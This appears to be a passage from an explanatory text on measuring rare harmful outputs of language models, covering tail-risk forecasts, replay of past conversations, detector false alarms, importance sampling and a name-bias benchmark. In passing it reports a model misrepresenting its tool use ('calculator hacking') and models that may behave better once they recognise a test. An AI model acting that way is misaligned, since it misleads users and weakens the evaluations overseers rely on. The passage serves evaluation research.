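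If the team ran 1,000 prompts with these probabilities once each, it would probably see no failures. Yet the forecast implies that about ten in ten million prompts would fail at least 8% of the time.

Failures can also add up when no single prompt is especially likely to fail. If each of ten million prompts had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, we would expect ten failures, and the chance of getting none would be below 0.01%.

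To check the method on Anthropic models from 2024, Jones and colleagues generated large pools of prompts, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared them with samples of 10,000 to 90,000. For harmful requests, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some forecasts missed badly, so the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50.

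A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe to release.

The researchers also forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power, using multiple-choice questions and varied system prompts. On average, the forecast for the riskiest system prompt was off by 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

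The method assumes that test prompts and live prompts come from the same distribution. It would fail if live prompts included a kind of request missing from the test, or if people changed their requests in response to the model. It also relies on only ten prompts, so the forecast depends on which ones are in the sample. The comparisons covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to extend to billions of requests, but they didn't test that.

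### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer can make test prompts resemble real use by taking them from past traffic. In the replay method described earlier, a new model answers conversations from an older model's deployment. Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, including sexual content that OpenAI disallows and lies about the use of tools. The model graders used for the forecast also measured the actual rates after the release.

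OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 forecasts for three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently more common than others. A forecaster who assumed that the last model's rates would continue might also get a high correlation. Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with this baseline for GPT-5.4.

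| Change in the actual rate | Kinds of behaviour | Replay forecast was closer |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 11 | 8 |
| By less | 9 | 3 |

Overall, replay was not significantly better than assuming no change. It did better when the rate changed a lot, which is when a forecast is most useful, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change. Across the releases, replay predicted the direction of these large changes correctly 84% of the time. On the behaviours that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

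The GPT-5.4 forecast that proved far too low was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective test found that replay would have revealed it before that release. Replay can therefore reveal a new problem even when it estimates the rate poorly.

The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but used software that they had updated after the model came out, so the forecasts were not strictly made before release.

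Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test, and a model that recognises one may behave better. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and almost all traditional tests.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, a behaviour could occur almost 50 times a day and still be below that threshold. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen about once a day at that volume, but it has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million messages.

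Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with the private conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. The estimates were still accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, at least for ChatGPT, which also produced the WildChat conversations.

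### Ten thousand false alarms for 95 real ones

After release, a team can run an automatic detector on every reply. Suppose 100 of a day's ten million replies are harmful, and the detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| Replies | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |
| All | 10,000,000 | about 10,095 |

The detector's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, is 95/10,095, or 0.9%. The detector is accurate on both kinds of reply, but harmless replies are 100,000 times as common, so even a tiny error rate on them produces most of the flags. At one minute per flag, reviewers would need 168 hours to check each day's flags and find the 95 harmful replies.

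Catching the last five harmful replies would barely change the precision, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would raise it to almost 50%. A second detector, applied only to flagged replies, could raise precision even further if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. However, both detectors may misclassify the same borderline cases. Dobi and colleagues report that experts at Pinterest who check false positives usually find material close to the limit of the policy.

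As with users' flags, a small mistake about the false-alarm rate would ruin an estimate based on the number of flags. If the team believed the rate was 0.09% when it was actually 0.1%, the correction used for model judges would give an estimate of about 1,150 harmful replies instead of 100.

### Sampling risky replies without distorting the rate

Reviewers can read a sample of replies instead, but a random sample will contain few rare harms. If they read 10,000 of the ten million replies at random, they'll find an average of 0.1 of the 100 harmful ones, so on nine days out of ten they'll find none. They would find more by reading mainly replies that a detector scored as high risk, but the rate of harm in that sample would greatly overstate the rate among all replies.

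The solution is to give every reply a known chance of selection and to weight each harmful reply by one divided by that chance. If $\pi_i$ is the chance of selecting reply $i$, then

$$\text{estimated harmful replies}=\sum_{\text{harmful replies in the sample}}\frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

This is unbiased because a harmful reply enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and then counts as $1/\pi_i$ replies. On average, it contributes $\pi_i\times1/\pi_i=1$, whatever its risk score.

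Here the reviewers spend most of the same 10,000 readings on high-risk replies. (The numbers are invented.)

| Risk score | Replies | Harmful | Replies read | Chance of selection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100,000 | 80 | 8,000 | 8% | 12.5 |
| Low | 9,900,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.02% | 4,950 |

On a typical day the reviewers find about six harmful replies in the high-risk group, which gives an estimate of about 80. About once every 250 days they also find one in the low-risk group, and that day's estimate jumps to around 5,000. Over many days the estimates average the correct 100, so the method is unbiased, but it is imprecise because hardly any single day's estimate is close to 100. If a reviewer mislabels one harmless reply in the low-risk group as harmful, that also adds 4,950 to the day's estimate.

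Dobi and colleagues set each post's chance of selection in proportion to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives even a post with a very low score some chance of selection, so harm that the detector missed completely can still enter the estimate. New posts without a score get a typical one. A detector that gets worse makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the score only affects which posts the system labels.

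*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same principle, called importance sampling, to the replies to a single prompt. It samples replies from altered models that produce harmful ones more often, so researchers need fewer samples to estimate how often the original model produces them.

OpenAI has announced a tool called LASER that uses classifiers to pick high-value data for safety evaluation. A team that picks risky conversations this way can use them to find problems, but it would need to record each one's chance of selection to calculate an unbiased rate.

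### Is a difference between groups larger than chance?

Some harm is visible only when answers are compared. A refund denial may look reasonable on its own, but it is discriminatory if the same request under another name would have succeeded. Since a model can also change its answer when the name stays the same, a team needs to know how much answers to identical requests vary before it attributes a difference to the name.

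AgentFairBench, a benchmark by Morla and colleagues, tests whether the race and gender suggested by a name change a model's decisions on job applications, loans and medical urgency. Each invented profile appears under six names, which suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman, with everything else unchanged. The benchmark also repeats identical requests to measure the noise floor, which is how much decisions vary when nothing in the request changes. The 7,909 decisions, collected in June and August 2026, come from Anthropic's hosted Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B.

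The gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is, on average, wider than the gap between two. With dice, the gap averages 4.1 for six and 1.9 for two. For noise that follows a bell curve, the six-score gap averages 2.25 times the two-score gap. In an earlier draft, the gap across scores for six names was about 2.4 times the gap between two identical repeats, and this was reported as substantial disparity. Almost all of it was an artefact of comparing six scores with two. The corrected benchmark compares the spread across six names with the spread noise would produce across six identical requests.

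The table shows the corrected results for job applications scored from 0 to 100, when the model decided directly.

| Model | Average spread across six names | Spread divided by noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 11.6 points | 0.98 |
| Sonnet | 5.6 points | 0.97 |
| Fable | 4.2 points | 0.95 |

Haiku's scores had a spread of 11.6 points across names, but repeated runs showed that they would vary about as much with a single name. Morla and colleagues tested 19 combinations of hosted model, task and prompt style. The ratio of the spread across names to the spread expected from a single name ranged from 0.68 to 1.02, and no combination was clearly above 1.

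A difference smaller than this noise floor can still be real. Random noise raises different groups' scores on different profiles, so it largely cancels in an average, but a consistent preference doesn't. The researchers also averaged each group's scores over 24 profiles and checked how often randomly shuffling the group labels within each profile produced equally large differences. Three of the hosted combinations, two with Sonnet and one with Fable, showed a significant group effect, all for job applications. Llama also showed a significant group effect.

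In all four cases, applications with names suggesting white men scored lowest. The gap between the highest and lowest group averages was only 1.4 to 2.7 points, but small differences can affect decisions near a threshold. In one of the Sonnet combinations, the model advanced 50% of applications with white male names and 65% of those with Black female names.

This is weak evidence about hiring in general. The 24 profiles were invented, each group had only five names, and names also suggest social class. Choosing the lowest of six groups after seeing the results makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one. The difference went in the same direction in a second set of profiles, but that set used the same names.

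Requiring a difference to exceed the noise floor is sound only if both refer to the same quantity. A team should compare the spread within a single case with the noise in a single case, and a difference between averages with the noise in those averages, which is much smaller.

A result below the floor doesn't prove equal treatment either. With 24 profiles and two repeats, the benchmark would detect a shift in one group's scores only 66% of the time if the shift were half the noise's standard deviation. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three repeats of each, which would raise the detection rate to 97%. For the refund shop, that would mean sending each of 36 requests three times under each of six names, for a total of 648 replies.
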